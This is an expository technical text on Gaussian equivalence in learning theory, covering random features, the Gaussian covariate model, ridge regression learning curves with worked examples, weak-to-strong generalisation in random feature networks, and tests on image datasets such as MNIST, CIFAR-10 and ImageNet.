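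The proportional limit matters much more because, with n and p proportional to d, the training set is too small for the model to pick out the quadratic and higher parts of the features. Wen and colleagues show that the equivalence can fail when the numbers of samples and features grow as d². The first layer must also be independent of the training inputs, so the theorem does not apply to networks whose first layer is trained.

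Convexity supports the leave-one-out step because a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty has a single minimiser, and removing one example moves it only a little. Without convexity, removing one example could move the minimiser to a distant minimum, and the leave-one-out weights would then be a poor starting point for estimating that example's effect.

The proof also depends on the inputs being Gaussian, because it repeatedly uses the fact that uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. The theorem therefore allows a theorist to replace non-Gaussian features of Gaussian inputs with Gaussian ones, but it does not cover inputs such as real photographs.

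Most of the proof would also work for a fixed F with nearly orthogonal columns. Hu and Lu need the randomness of F only to bound the largest fitted weight, and they leave open whether the same bound holds for fixed matrices.

### Data from a trained generator

The hidden manifold model uses the same formula to produce data. In the present notation, it turns the D latent Gaussian numbers c into an image with N pixels,

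xᵢ = σ(vᵢ·c), i = 1, …, N,

where the vectors vᵢ have length one. The weights of this one-layer generator may come from training, in which case the vᵢ are neither random nor independent of one another. For this case Goldt and colleagues prove a central limit theorem. It bounds the distance to a Gaussian that appears in their definition of the Gaussian equivalence property, for fixed student and teacher weights.

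To define the distance, they combine all the weighted sums into one number, using coefficients whose squares add up to at most one. They then compare the average of a smooth function of that number under the two distributions. The distance is the largest difference over all such combinations and all functions whose second and third derivatives never exceed one in size. If the distance goes to zero, the distributions converge and so do their second moments.

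One contribution to the bound depends only on the generator:

(1 + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)⁴)/√N,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. For random vectors the sum stays bounded as N and D grow together, so this contribution vanishes. It also tolerates a few strongly correlated pixels. With N = 10,000, √N is 100, and three identical vectors would add only 6 to the sum, though ten would add 90. The central limit theorem of Hu and Lu, by contrast, requires every pair of weight vectors to be nearly orthogonal. The extra freedom is useful for trained generators, where some units may well have learnt almost the same thing.

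Another term in the bound measures how strongly the teacher's weights line up with the vectors vᵢ. The remaining terms depend on how the student's weights line up with two matrices built from the inner products vᵢ·vⱼ. If the student's weights point along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue does not shrink as N grows, the bound does not go to zero.

The second Hermite coefficient c₂ matters here because the covariance between the quadratic parts of two pixels is proportional to (vᵢ·vⱼ)², which is never negative, so the contributions from different pairs add up. The covariances between the linear parts and between the cubic parts are proportional to vᵢ·vⱼ and (vᵢ·vⱼ)³. For random vectors, these are positive about as often as negative, so they largely cancel. The quadratic parts vary together because they all depend on the length of c. When c is longer than usual, (vᵢ·c)² tends to be larger than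 usual for every pixel.

When the vectors are random and c₂ is nonzero, Goldt and colleagues find one eigenvalue that stays of order one, with the all-ones vector as its eigenvector. The student's weights must be nearly orthogonal to this vector, so their average must be close to zero. If the activation function is odd, c₂ is zero and this restriction disappears. In both cases, the distance to the Gaussian then shrinks as 1/√N.

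A surrogate with independent noise has the wrong variance along the all-ones direction, in which every pixel has weight 1/√N. If the quadratic parts of the pixels, each scaled to variance one, were independent, their weighted sum would have variance 1. Their positive covariances raise it to about 1 + N/D, which is 2 when N = D. A surrogate built from the true covariance matrix has the correct variance.

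The weighted sum in this example is still close to Gaussian because the squared length of c is a sum of many independent terms. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a student's weighted sums to be close to Gaussian.

Correlations throughout the generator make the condition harder to meet. Goldt and colleagues gave the generator's weights a common mean, so that all the vᵢ shared a component that shrank as N^(−β). For β of at least 1/6, all but the largest eigenvalue of each matrix appeared to shrink as N grew, so the student would have only the all-ones direction to avoid. At β = 1/7, some other eigenvalues also did not appear to shrink over the sizes they tested, so the student would have more directions to avoid.

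Their proof also uses swapping, but it swaps the pixels of one image rather than the examples of a training set. It replaces each pixel σ(vᵢ·c) with its linear part plus independent Gaussian noise. The replacement has the same mean and variance as the pixel, and the same covariance with vᵢ·c, so the leading terms of the change cancel.

The theorem holds for any fixed weights that satisfy its conditions, so one can apply it to a trained student's weights and a new image. But it does not predict whether training will produce weights that satisfy those conditions.

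### A condition on all the weights that training might choose

Montanari and Saeed (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, made this missing piece the central assumption of a general theorem. Let x be the feature vector, let g now stand for its Gaussian surrogate, and let S be a set of weight vectors that contains the ones training can choose. The condition is that, for every bounded function ψ with bounded slope,

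the maximum over θ in S of |E[ψ(θ·x)] − E[ψ(θ·g)]|

goes to zero as the dimension grows. In other words, even the least Gaussian projection in S must become Gaussian in the limit. The features need not have independent coordinates, and they need not come from a random first layer.

The example with 10,000 coordinates of ±1 shows why the maximum is needed. The condition holds by the ordinary central limit theorem if S contains only vectors whose weight is spread over many coordinates, but it fails if S also contains the vector with all its weight on the first coordinate. A random draw would practically never produce such a vector, but training moves the weights toward it when the label equals the first coordinate. Whether the surrogate is valid can therefore depend on the labels as well as the inputs, because the labels influence the trained weights.

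In the theorem for random features, the bound on the largest fitted weight defines the set S. Hu and Lu can prove that bound because their first layer is random. For a first layer or dataset without such structure, researchers have to show separately that the trained weights stay in a set where projections are Gaussian. This is usually the hardest assumption to justify. Means and covariances alone are not enough to justify it, because a dataset and its Gaussian surrogate share them even when some projections of the data are far from Gaussian.

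Training the model and plotting its scores on new data gives a partial check of the condition. If the histogram is clearly non-Gaussian, the condition fails for any set containing the trained weights. A bell curve is weaker evidence, because it concerns only one weight vector and does not show that the score is jointly Gaussian with the signal behind the labels.

Montanari and Saeed also do not assume the strong convexity used in the leave-one-out argument. They show that the training error has the same limit for the real and surrogate features even if the objective has many minima. Their conclusion about test error is weaker in that case, because weights that fit the training data almost equally well can perform differently on new data. It concerns the lowest test error among these near-minimisers.

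They verified the condition for certain random features models and neural tangent models, whose features are the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its initial weights. Wen and colleagues list further settings where other researchers have proved the equivalence. These include mixtures of Gaussians with random labels, and ridge regression with kernels or random features for inputs on a sphere. In the ridge regression setting, the sample size may grow as a power of the dimension.

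### Several frozen layers

In *Deterministic Equivalent and Error Universality of Deep Random Features Learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to networks with several random, frozen layers and a trained readout. They proved that the Gaussian surrogate gives the right test error for ridge regression when the student and the teacher have the same frozen layers. They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for other convex losses and for students and teachers with different layers.

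The surrogate for a deep network applies the same replacement at each layer. Suppose every layer uses erf(t/√2), with signals rescaled so that each unit's input has variance one. Then 95.5 per cent of the first layer's output variance is linear in the original input, and the surrogate replaces the rest with noise. The same happens at the second layer, which reduces the linear share to 0.955², or about 91 per cent. The share falls to about 87 per cent after three layers and 63 per cent after ten. In the proportional limit, a stack of random layers therefore behaves like one random linear map with added noise, and extra depth does not help the readout fit a nonlinear teacher.

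## Computing a learning curve from means and covariances

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for calculating test errors from covariance matrices. For ridge regression, the method is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The Gaussian covariate model

In the Gaussian covariate model, each example has two lists of numbers, the teacher features u and the student features v. Together they form a Gaussian vector with mean zero, so three covariance matrices describe its distribution completely: Ψ for the teacher features, Ω for the student features, and Φ for the covariances between the two lists. The teacher computes a weighted sum t = w*·u, and the label is t itself or a function of it, such as its sign. The student computes a score s = θ·v, where θ minimises a convex loss with a ridge penalty over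 n examples. The number of student features is d, which for a plain linear model equals the input dimension.

The model needs separate lists because labels often depend on something other than the student's features. In the hidden manifold model, for instance, the teacher acts on the latent numbers and the student on the pixels. The model can also include label noise, which *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022) represents as extra teacher features independent of all the student features.

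For random features of standard Gaussian inputs, the three matrices follow from the first-layer weights and the constants μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂. For images from a generator, they can be estimated by drawing many samples and averaging the products of their features. For a real dataset, the averages are taken over the whole dataset, but the teacher is unknown. Loureiro and colleagues show that ridge regression doesn't require knowing the teacher if some weighted sum of teacher features reproduces every label. The formulas then depend on the teacher only through the mean square of the labels and the labels' covariances with the student features, which are both averages over the dataset.

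The formulas are proven for Gaussian features. Applying them to other data relies on Gaussian equivalence, which Loureiro and colleagues conjecture holds for a wide class of datasets and features.

### The order parameters and their equations

For fixed student weights, t and s are jointly Gaussian, so three order parameters determine their distribution:

T = E[t²], m = E[ts], q = E[s²].

If the label is t, the mean squared test error is

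R = E[(t − s)²] = T − 2m + q.

If the teacher and student both output signs, the arccosine formula applies with ρ = m/√(Tq).

T is known in advance, and in the proportional limit m and q for the trained weights converge to fixed numbers. Loureiro and colleagues prove that these numbers are part of the unique solution to six equations in six unknowns. A computer can solve the equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly substituting the latest values back into them.

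For ridge regression, the system simplifies. Rotate the student features so that they are uncorrelated. Let ωᵢ be the variance of the i-th rotated feature, which is an eigenvalue of Ω, and let cᵢ be that feature's covariance with the label. If the student minimises (1/n) Σ (y − s)² + λ‖θ‖², the equations are

κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ ωᵢ/(ωᵢ + κ),

m = Σ cᵢ²/(ωᵢ + κ),

q = Σ ωᵢcᵢ²/(ωᵢ + κ)² + (R/n) Σ ωᵢ²/(ωᵢ + κ)²,

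together with R = T − 2m + q.

κ is an effective penalty. With unlimited data and a penalty of κ, ridge regression would give the i-th rotated feature the weight cᵢ/(ωᵢ + κ). Those weights produce the m above and the first sum in q. A finite training set thus raises the penalty from λ to κ and adds random errors to the weights, which contribute the second sum in q. These errors grow with R because whatever the student cannot predict acts as noise in the fit. R therefore appears on both sides of its equation, but only linearly, so it can be found with simple algebra once κ is known.

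The same solution gives the training error, (λ/κ)²R. The leave-one-out argument in the proof for random features explains the factor (λ/κ)². When an example is added to the training set, its prediction moves from the leave-one-out score towards the label, and a fraction λ/κ of the gap remains. For other losses, the size of this move depends on the loss, and one has to solve all six equations.

### The simplest case, with numbers

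Let the inputs be d independent coordinates with variance one, and let the label be β·x plus noise of variance σ². Every ωᵢ is then 1, cᵢ is βᵢ, and T = ‖β‖² + σ². With r = n/d samples per dimension and r above 1, κ goes to zero as the penalty vanishes. The equations become m = ‖β‖² and q = ‖β‖² + R/r, so that

R = σ² + R/r, or R = σ² r/(r − 1).

This is the formula from the background section with the noise on the new label included. The ratio λ/κ tends to 1 − 1/r, so the training error is σ²(r − 1)/r. The size and direction of β do not matter.

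For σ² = 0.3, the test error is 0.6 and the training error is 0.15 at two samples per dimension. At 1.1 samples per dimension, the model fits its training data almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.027, but its test error rises to 3.3, about 120 times the training error.

The student has d weights, and with n only slightly larger than d it can use them to fit most of the noise. The training error retains only a fraction (n − d)/n of the noise variance, which is 9 per cent at r = 1.1. Fitting the noise increases the error on new inputs because the training inputs vary very little in some directions. Least squares divides by the sample variance along each direction. The smallest sample variance is about 0.086 at r = 2 but only 0.002 at r = 1.1, so small amounts of noise lead to very large weights. The average reciprocal of the sample variances rises from 2 to 11 between the same two values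 of r.

With ‖β‖ = 1 and r = 1.1, a penalty of only λ = 0.1 raises κ to about 0.32 and lowers the test error from 3.3 to 0.75.

With fewer samples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and a vanishing penalty selects the shortest. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that κ tends to d/n − 1, which is positive, as the penalty vanishes. At half a sample per dimension, κ is 1, so the fitted weights are on average half the true ones even with almost no penalty. With ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.3, the test error there is 1.1, well below its value just above r = 1.

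These curves do not require exactly Gaussian inputs. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyses fits without a penalty for inputs that are linear transforms of independent entries, and for the features of a random one-layer network. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) obtains the two formulas for r above 1 when the inputs come from two Gaussian clusters with opposite means and identity covariance. In that case, the formulas hold for any direction of the teacher's weights, including along the line between the clusters.

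### Which directions the student learns

For inputs with unequal variances and a linear teacher, cᵢ = ωᵢβᵢ and the test error becomes

R = (σ² + Σ ωᵢβᵢ² κ²/(ωᵢ + κ)²)/(1 − g), with g = (1/n) Σ ωᵢ²/(ωᵢ + κ)².

Here ωᵢβᵢ² is the part of the label's variance that comes from direction i, and κ²/(ωᵢ + κ)² is the fraction of it that the student misses on average. That fraction is close to zero when ωᵢ is much larger than κ and close to one when ωᵢ is much smaller. Dividing by 1 − g accounts for the random errors in the weights.

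Take 1,000 input directions, 100 of them strong with variance 9 and 900 weak with variance 1/9. With 180 examples and a vanishing penalty, the equation for κ is

100 × 9/(9 + κ) + 900 × (1/9)/(1/9 + κ) = 180,

and κ = 1 solves it exactly. The student therefore learns on average 90 per cent of each strong coefficient and 10 per cent of each weak one, and misses 1 per cent of the label's variance in the strong directions and 81 per cent in the weak ones. The value of g is 0.5.

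Two targets with the same signal variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.1 can have different test errors. If the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, the test error is (0.1 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.22. If it lies entirely in the weak directions, the test error is (0.1 + 0.81)/0.5 = 1.82, which is worse than the 1.1 from always predicting zero. The input covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so a student's error depends on how the target lines up with the leading directions as well as on the eigenvalues.

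| Examples | Test error, signal in strong directions | Test error, signal in weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.22 | 1.82 |
| 549 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tripling the data from 180 to 549 examples more than halves the error for the second target but slightly raises it for the first. The student had already learned the strong directions, and much of what it now fits in the weak ones is noise. At 2,000 examples the two errors are equal, because without a penalty neither the spectrum nor the alignment affects the error once n exceeds d.

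Widely separated variances can also produce several error peaks. Bodin and Macris considered noiseless labels and three equally large groups of directions with very different variances. The error peaks where n equals the number of directions in the strongest group, and again where n equals the number in the two strongest groups combined. At each of these points, the student has just enough examples to fit the stronger directions, and the signal in the weaker ones acts as noise. There is no peak at n = d, because by then no signal is left to act as noise. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) extends the analysis to Gaussian data in which each example has its own covariance matrix, which may have zero variance in some directions. The pattern of zeros in these matrices determines the number and positions of the peaks.

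In many problems the variances fall off gradually. Suppose ωᵢ is proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1, and direction i contributes a share of the label's variance proportional to i^(−a), with a between 1 and 2b + 1. With n examples, roughly the first n directions have variances above κ. Without noise, the error is then proportional to the label variance contributed by the remaining directions, which shrinks as n^(1−a). If a = 1.5, halving the error takes four times as many examples. Atanasov and colleagues use such spectra as a solvable model of neural scaling laws, which describe how the errors of large networks fall as power laws in the amount of data and the number of parameters.

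### Following a network through training

The equations so far describe the weights at the end of training. Goldt and colleagues use Gaussian equivalence to follow a two-layer student network throughout one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which trains both layers. As in their conjecture, the inputs come from a generator and the teacher acts on the latent numbers.

The order parameters are now the averages of products of two hidden units' weighted sums, where both units are in the student, both are in the teacher, or one is in each. Each training step changes them slightly. The average change depends on averages of products such as the slope of one unit's activation times the output of a second unit times the weighted sum of a third. If all the weighted sums are jointly Gaussian, these averages are functions of the current order parameters. The order parameters' current values then determine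 how fast they change, so they obey a closed system of differential equations. For a network with N inputs, one unit of time in these equations corresponds to N training steps.

When inputs are correlated, the student learns at different speeds in different directions. Goldt and colleagues therefore project the student's weights onto the eigenvectors of the input covariance matrix and follow the overlaps separately for each eigenvalue. The equations for different eigenvalues are coupled through the overall order parameters, which are weighted averages of the separate overlaps. Terms proportional to the learning rate η describe the average movement of the weights, and a term proportional to η² describes the noise from using a single example at each step.

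A single linear unit shows how the eigenvalues affect the speed of learning. Along a direction with variance ω, the average difference between the student's and the teacher's weight shrinks as e^(−ηωt). With variances of 9 and 1/9, as in the example above, the student takes 81 times as long to learn the low-variance directions as the high-variance ones.

These equations depend on the generator only through two matrices: the covariances among the pixels and the covariances between the pixels and the latent numbers. Two generators with the same matrices therefore have identical predicted learning curves throughout training, even if their depths, architectures and images are very different. For deep generators, this prediction depends on the Deep Gaussian Equivalence Conjecture.

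Bodin and Macris solve a related problem in which a linear student trains repeatedly on one fixed training set by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They derive the test error of the Gaussian covariate model at every training time, and in the limit of infinite time it agrees with the result of Loureiro and colleagues. The student takes longest to fit the directions in which the training inputs vary least. Fitting these directions also amplifies noise, so error peaks build up late in training and stopping early can avoid them.

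### Weak-to-strong generalisation

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to weak-to-strong generalisation, in random features models with inputs on a sphere. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a large model, trained only on the predictions of a smaller one, becomes more accurate than the smaller one. The smaller model, or teacher, is itself a trained model with p hidden units. It learns the true target from unlimited data, so all its error comes from its limited width. The larger model, or student, is infinitely wide and learns the teacher's predictions by gradient flow.

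Let ψⱼ be the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide model's kernel, and let fⱼ² be the share of the target's mean square in the j-th eigendirection. The predicted teacher error is

Σ fⱼ² ν/(ψⱼ + ν), where ν solves Σ ψⱼ/(ψⱼ + ν) = p.

The equation for ν has the same form as the one for κ without a penalty, with hidden units in place of examples. The teacher represents directions with ψⱼ well above ν, but not those with ψⱼ well below it.

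By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψⱼt) of the teacher's component in direction j. It therefore learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, and these can contain most of the target. The teacher's mistakes lie mostly in directions with smaller eigenvalues, so the student copies these mistakes later. With unlimited training, the student's error converges to the teacher's, but it can be much lower at an intermediate time. According to the formulas, when the target has mean square one, the student's error is always at least the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of 0.0001 at best.

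For rectified linear units, Oliveira and Paquette find that a well-chosen stopping time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the target is a spherical harmonic, the counterpart on a sphere of a polynomial of a given degree. If the target has degree two and the teacher has d³ hidden units, the teacher's error shrinks as 1/d and the student's as 1/d². The student cannot recover parts of the target that the teacher had too few hidden units to represent. With the same teacher, if a degree-four component makes up a share of order 1/d of the target's mean square, the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

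The calculation treats the features as Gaussian, although they are nonlinear functions of points on a sphere. Oliveira and Paquette state this as an assumption, without proof. They need a strong version of it, in which the ratio of the true error to the predicted error tends to one, because both errors go to zero and a vanishing difference between them would not establish the rates. Related theorems cover a single round of training, but here the second model learns from the first one's output. In simulations with a degree-two target, d³ hidden units and d of 8, 16 and 28, the losses followed the predicted curves closely.

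In 2025 Medvedev and colleagues proved an upper bound on the student's error in the same setup without assuming Gaussian features. At the corresponding stopping time, their bound guarantees an improvement for a degree-two target only if the teacher's width grows faster than d⁴, whereas under the Gaussian assumption any power of d above d² is enough. The predicted squaring of the error at a width of d³ therefore depends on the Gaussian assumption and the simulations.

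## Tests on generated images and real image datasets

Testing the principle on images requires the images' covariances, a source of labels and a model simple enough for the equations to describe. Generated images are easier to use because a generator can produce as many as are needed to estimate the covariances, and an artificial teacher can compute labels from the latent numbers behind each image. Real datasets are finite, and nobody knows the function that produces their labels. The early experiments, from 2020 to 2022, progressed from generated images with artificial labels to real images with real labels, and some of the predictions failed.

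### Generated images and artificial labels

In 2020 Goldt and colleagues tested their equations on two kinds of trained generator. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. It had five convolutional layers and was trained on greyscale images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The other was a normalising flow, a chain of invertible steps that turns Gaussian noise into images. It had about 6.3 million parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10. A flow has as many latent numbers as pixel values, here 3,072, whereas a GAN of this type has only about 100 latent numbers. The flow therefore suits a theory in which both numbers grow together.

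In both experiments, a teacher with one or two hidden units and random weights generated synthetic labels from the latent numbers. On the flow's images, a student with two hidden units learned by one-pass stochastic gradient descent. Its test error and order parameters closely followed the solution of the differential equations over a single training run. On the GAN's images, the student was a logistic regression (a linear classifier with a smooth convex loss) on random features. The predicted test errors matched the measured ones for several numbers of features.

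These images look fairly realistic, but the task does not resemble image recognition, because a random teacher's labels are unrelated to whether the picture shows a cat or a truck. The teacher's weights are also spread over all the latent numbers, so training is unlikely to align the student with an unusual direction in the images.

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data …*, tested the statistics of the features rather than a learning curve. They generated images of chosen classes with BigGAN, a large GAN, and extracted features from them using several widely used networks. They then computed the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of feature vectors. Its eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors behaved like those of a Gram matrix computed from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and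 covariances. The same held in simulations with real photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

Seddik and colleagues' proof uses the fact that each layer of a GAN or a feature network stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Such functions, called Lipschitz functions, fluctuate very little when their input is a high-dimensional Gaussian vector. Length is one such function, and for a standard Gaussian vector with 10,000 coordinates it is about 100, give or take 0.7. They show that this property, called concentration, is enough for the Gram matrix to behave as if the features were Gaussian, provided the combined stretching factor of all layers stays bounded. BigGAN's training procedure limits that factor.

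But concentration does not make every direction Gaussian. For example, erf(t/√2) is Lipschitz, and a generator that applied it to each of many independent standard Gaussian numbers would produce pixels that are each uniform between −1 and 1. A classifier that relied on one such pixel would have a non-Gaussian score. Matching spectra are therefore better evidence that Gaussian equivalence holds for ridge regression than for other losses.

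### From artificial labels to real ones

Loureiro and colleagues made the labels more realistic in 2021. They trained a network on real CIFAR-10 images to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. It reached about 75 per cent accuracy, and they used it as the teacher to label images from a GAN. For the student, they trained a separate network on 30,000 of these generated images and saved its hidden layers at four stages, from random initial weights to 200 passes through the data. They then fitted a logistic regression to the features from each stage, using fresh images.

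With covariances estimated from a million generated images, the theory agreed very well with the measured classification error and training loss at every stage. It also reproduced the odd result that untrained features gave lower test errors than features from early in training. The principle can therefore work for trained features, a trained teacher and a loss other than squared error. However, the labels were synthetic, and each was the sign of a weighted sum of the teacher's features, which is exactly the form the theory assumes.

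For real datasets, Loureiro and colleagues computed the covariances from the whole dataset and trained on random subsets of it. The results depended heavily on which error they compared.

| Images | Student | Labels | Error compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN images | Logistic regression on network features | Trained teacher | Misclassification | Very good |
| MNIST | Ridge regression on pixels or fixed features | Real: odd or even digit | Squared error | Good, including the error peak |
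| Fashion-MNIST | Ridge regression on network features | Real: worn above or below the waist | Squared error | Very good |
| MNIST | Ridge regression, keeping only the sign | Real: odd or even digit | Misclassification | Clear mismatch |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | Logistic regression on pixels | Real: animal or not | Misclassification | Clear mismatch |

For MNIST, Loureiro and colleagues used fixed features that were either 1,953 random features or the same number of outputs from a scattering transform, a set of filters that involves no training. They also tested the kernel that the random features converge to as their number grows. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they took the features from a three-layer network at several stages of training. After 200 passes through the data, the theory still gave the right curve, even though the network's 2,352 features varied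 in only 380 independent directions.

These ridge regression tests averaged the error over the whole dataset, including the training subset. The network for Fashion-MNIST had also been trained on every image and label before the ridge regression began. This is a fair test of the equations, which treat the dataset as the entire population, but the curves do not show how well the models would do on new images.

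The predictions worsened as the training subset approached the size of the dataset. In a test of a neural tangent kernel on 8s and 9s from MNIST, the theory predicted that the error would fall to zero, but the measured error levelled off. The theory assumes that some weighted sum of the features gives every label exactly. With enough features, such a sum exists for any finite dataset, even if it would mislabel new images. A student trained on enough surrogate data can recover this sum and then makes no errors.

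The mismatch in MNIST misclassification is more surprising, because the theory had predicted the squared error of the same fitted weights well. To see how this can happen, suppose the score has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and is scaled to minimise the squared error. The mean squared error is then 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for any distribution. In the surrogate, the linear teacher's output is Gaussian and its sign gives the class, so the misclassification rate is arccos(0.8)/π, or about 20 per cent. Real labels are +1 or −1, and if the scores within each class are Gaussian with equal variance, the misclassification rate is only about 9 per cent.

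For CIFAR-10, the histogram of fitted scores differed from the theoretical one, particularly in the tails. The same kind of classifier had agreed with the theory on greyscale GAN images. But the two tests differed in both the images and the source of the labels, so either could have caused the failure. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether a different teacher would give better predictions for the real labels. One way to separate the two explanations would be to test real images with labels from a random teacher.

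### Estimating test error from the training data

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) used much larger networks: ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 18 to 101 layers. They took real labels from five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, and collections of flower and food photographs. Their features were the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its weights, either at random initial weights or after training on ImageNet.

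Kernel regression on the pretrained features performed reasonably well. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 19.0 per cent of test images, compared with 15.9 per cent for fine-tuning all layers and 33.9 per cent for a linear readout of the last layer.

To predict the mean squared test error, Wei and colleagues used generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s that needs only the training data. It divides the training error by the square of

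(1/n) Σ λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ),

where λ is the ridge penalty and the λ̂ᵢ are n eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, including zeros if there are fewer features than examples. The Gaussian theory explains why this works. According to that theory, the training error is (λ/κ)² times the test error, where κ is the effective penalty, and the average above estimates λ/κ. With two samples per dimension and a vanishing penalty, half of the n eigenvalues are zero and the average is 1/2. A training error of 0.15 then implies a test error of 0.6, as in the worked example for equal variances.

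The estimate was accurate over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, for both random and pretrained features. Bounds based on the size of the fitted weights did much worse. In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the quantity in those bounds grew with the amount of data while the test error fell. Wei and colleagues found that pretrained features do better than random ones because the target lines up with the leading directions of the pretrained features. From the eigenvalues alone, one would expect the random features to do better.

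This is good evidence that the theory correctly relates training error to test error on realistic features with real labels. It is weaker evidence that two moments are enough, because the method takes the training error as an input, and that error already reflects any structure in the labels. Wei and colleagues' proof also assumes a random-matrix law that non-Gaussian features can satisfy, so it does not require Gaussian features.

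### From pixel covariances to kernel eigenvalues

In all of these tests, the theorist first computes features on the images and then measures their statistics. Karkada and colleagues instead calculate what the kernel's features will look like from the covariance matrix of the pixels. The learning-curve equations for kernel regression take as inputs the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficient on each of the kernel's eigenfunctions, the functions that correspond to the principal directions of the features. Theorists usually find them by building a large matrix of similarities between images and diagonalising it, a step that Karkada and colleagues replace with a formula.

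The formula applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product. If all inputs have nearly the same length, such a kernel is a function of the inner product alone and has the expansion

K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + (c₂/2!)(x·x′)² + (c₃/3!)(x·x′)³ + …

The numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, … are the kernel's level coefficients. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) with width σ, c_ℓ is proportional to 1/σ^(2ℓ).

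Let γᵢ be the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance matrix, and let zᵢ be the image's coordinate along the i-th eigenvector, scaled to variance one. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. A product with degree αᵢ in zᵢ has the eigenvalue

c_ℓ γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ γ₃^α₃ …, where ℓ = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

They call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of a solution.

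As an example, take a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 10 and three directions with variances 1, 0.5 and 0.04. Leaving out a factor that all the eigenvalues share, c₁ is 0.1 and c₂ is 0.01. The largest eigenvalues after the constant are:

| Eigenfunction | Degree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| He₂(z₁) | 2 | 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
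| z₃ | 1 | 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 |
| He₂(z₂) | 2 | 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 |

Kernel regression learns these functions in roughly this order as the number of examples grows. It therefore learns a curved dependence on the strongest direction before a linear dependence on the weakest. The eigenvalues replace the variances ωᵢ in the equations for the effective penalty and the test error.

The Gaussian assumption enters when one works out the eigenfunctions degree by degree. With a wide kernel, the constant term in the expansion is much larger than the linear term, which is much larger than the quadratic term. In one dimension, the quadratic eigenfunction is therefore what remains of x² after one subtracts its best fit by a constant plus a linear term. For a Gaussian variable with variance γ, this remainder is proportional to He₂ and its eigenvalue is c₂γ². For a uniformly distributed variable with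 the same variance, the remainder varies less and the eigenvalue is only 0.4 times as large. The formula therefore depends on the fourth moment of the pixels, for which it uses the Gaussian value.

Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, a very wide Gaussian kernel and an inner-product kernel whose level coefficients fall off very quickly. For real images, they treat the formula as a hypothesis to test.

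### Learning curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet

The eigenvalue formula does not involve the labels, so Karkada and colleagues estimated the target's coefficients separately, from 80,000 labelled images, using 30,000 polynomials. If the images were exactly Gaussian, each coefficient would be the average of the label times the polynomial. On real images, the polynomials overlap slightly, so these averages count the shared part more than once. To correct for this, the researchers went through the polynomials in order of increasing degree and removed from each one its overlap with those before it (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation).

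Some of their targets were synthetic, such as a single Hermite polynomial of the image's coordinates. For these they predicted whole learning curves and the number of examples needed to reduce the mean squared error to 0.5. The predictions for polynomials of ImageNet images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, were accurate in both absolute value and scaling.

Other targets used the datasets' own class labels, coded as +1 and −1. On CIFAR-5m, the tasks included distinguishing vehicles from animals and domesticated animals from wild ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they included distinguishing even digits from odd ones and primes from composites. The predicted curves again agreed closely with the measured test errors, which Karkada and colleagues averaged over up to 50 trials with 5,000 test images each. Among the tests with class labels, only those on SVHN used photographs,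 because CIFAR-5m consists of more than five million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.

Two comparisons help to explain why the formula's predictions are accurate. When Karkada and colleagues replaced the pixel covariances with those of an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction, the predictions were clearly wrong. When they took the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from a similarity matrix of 25,000 images, the predictions worsened as the number of training examples approached 25,000. The formula avoids this problem because it does not depend on a finite similarity matrix.

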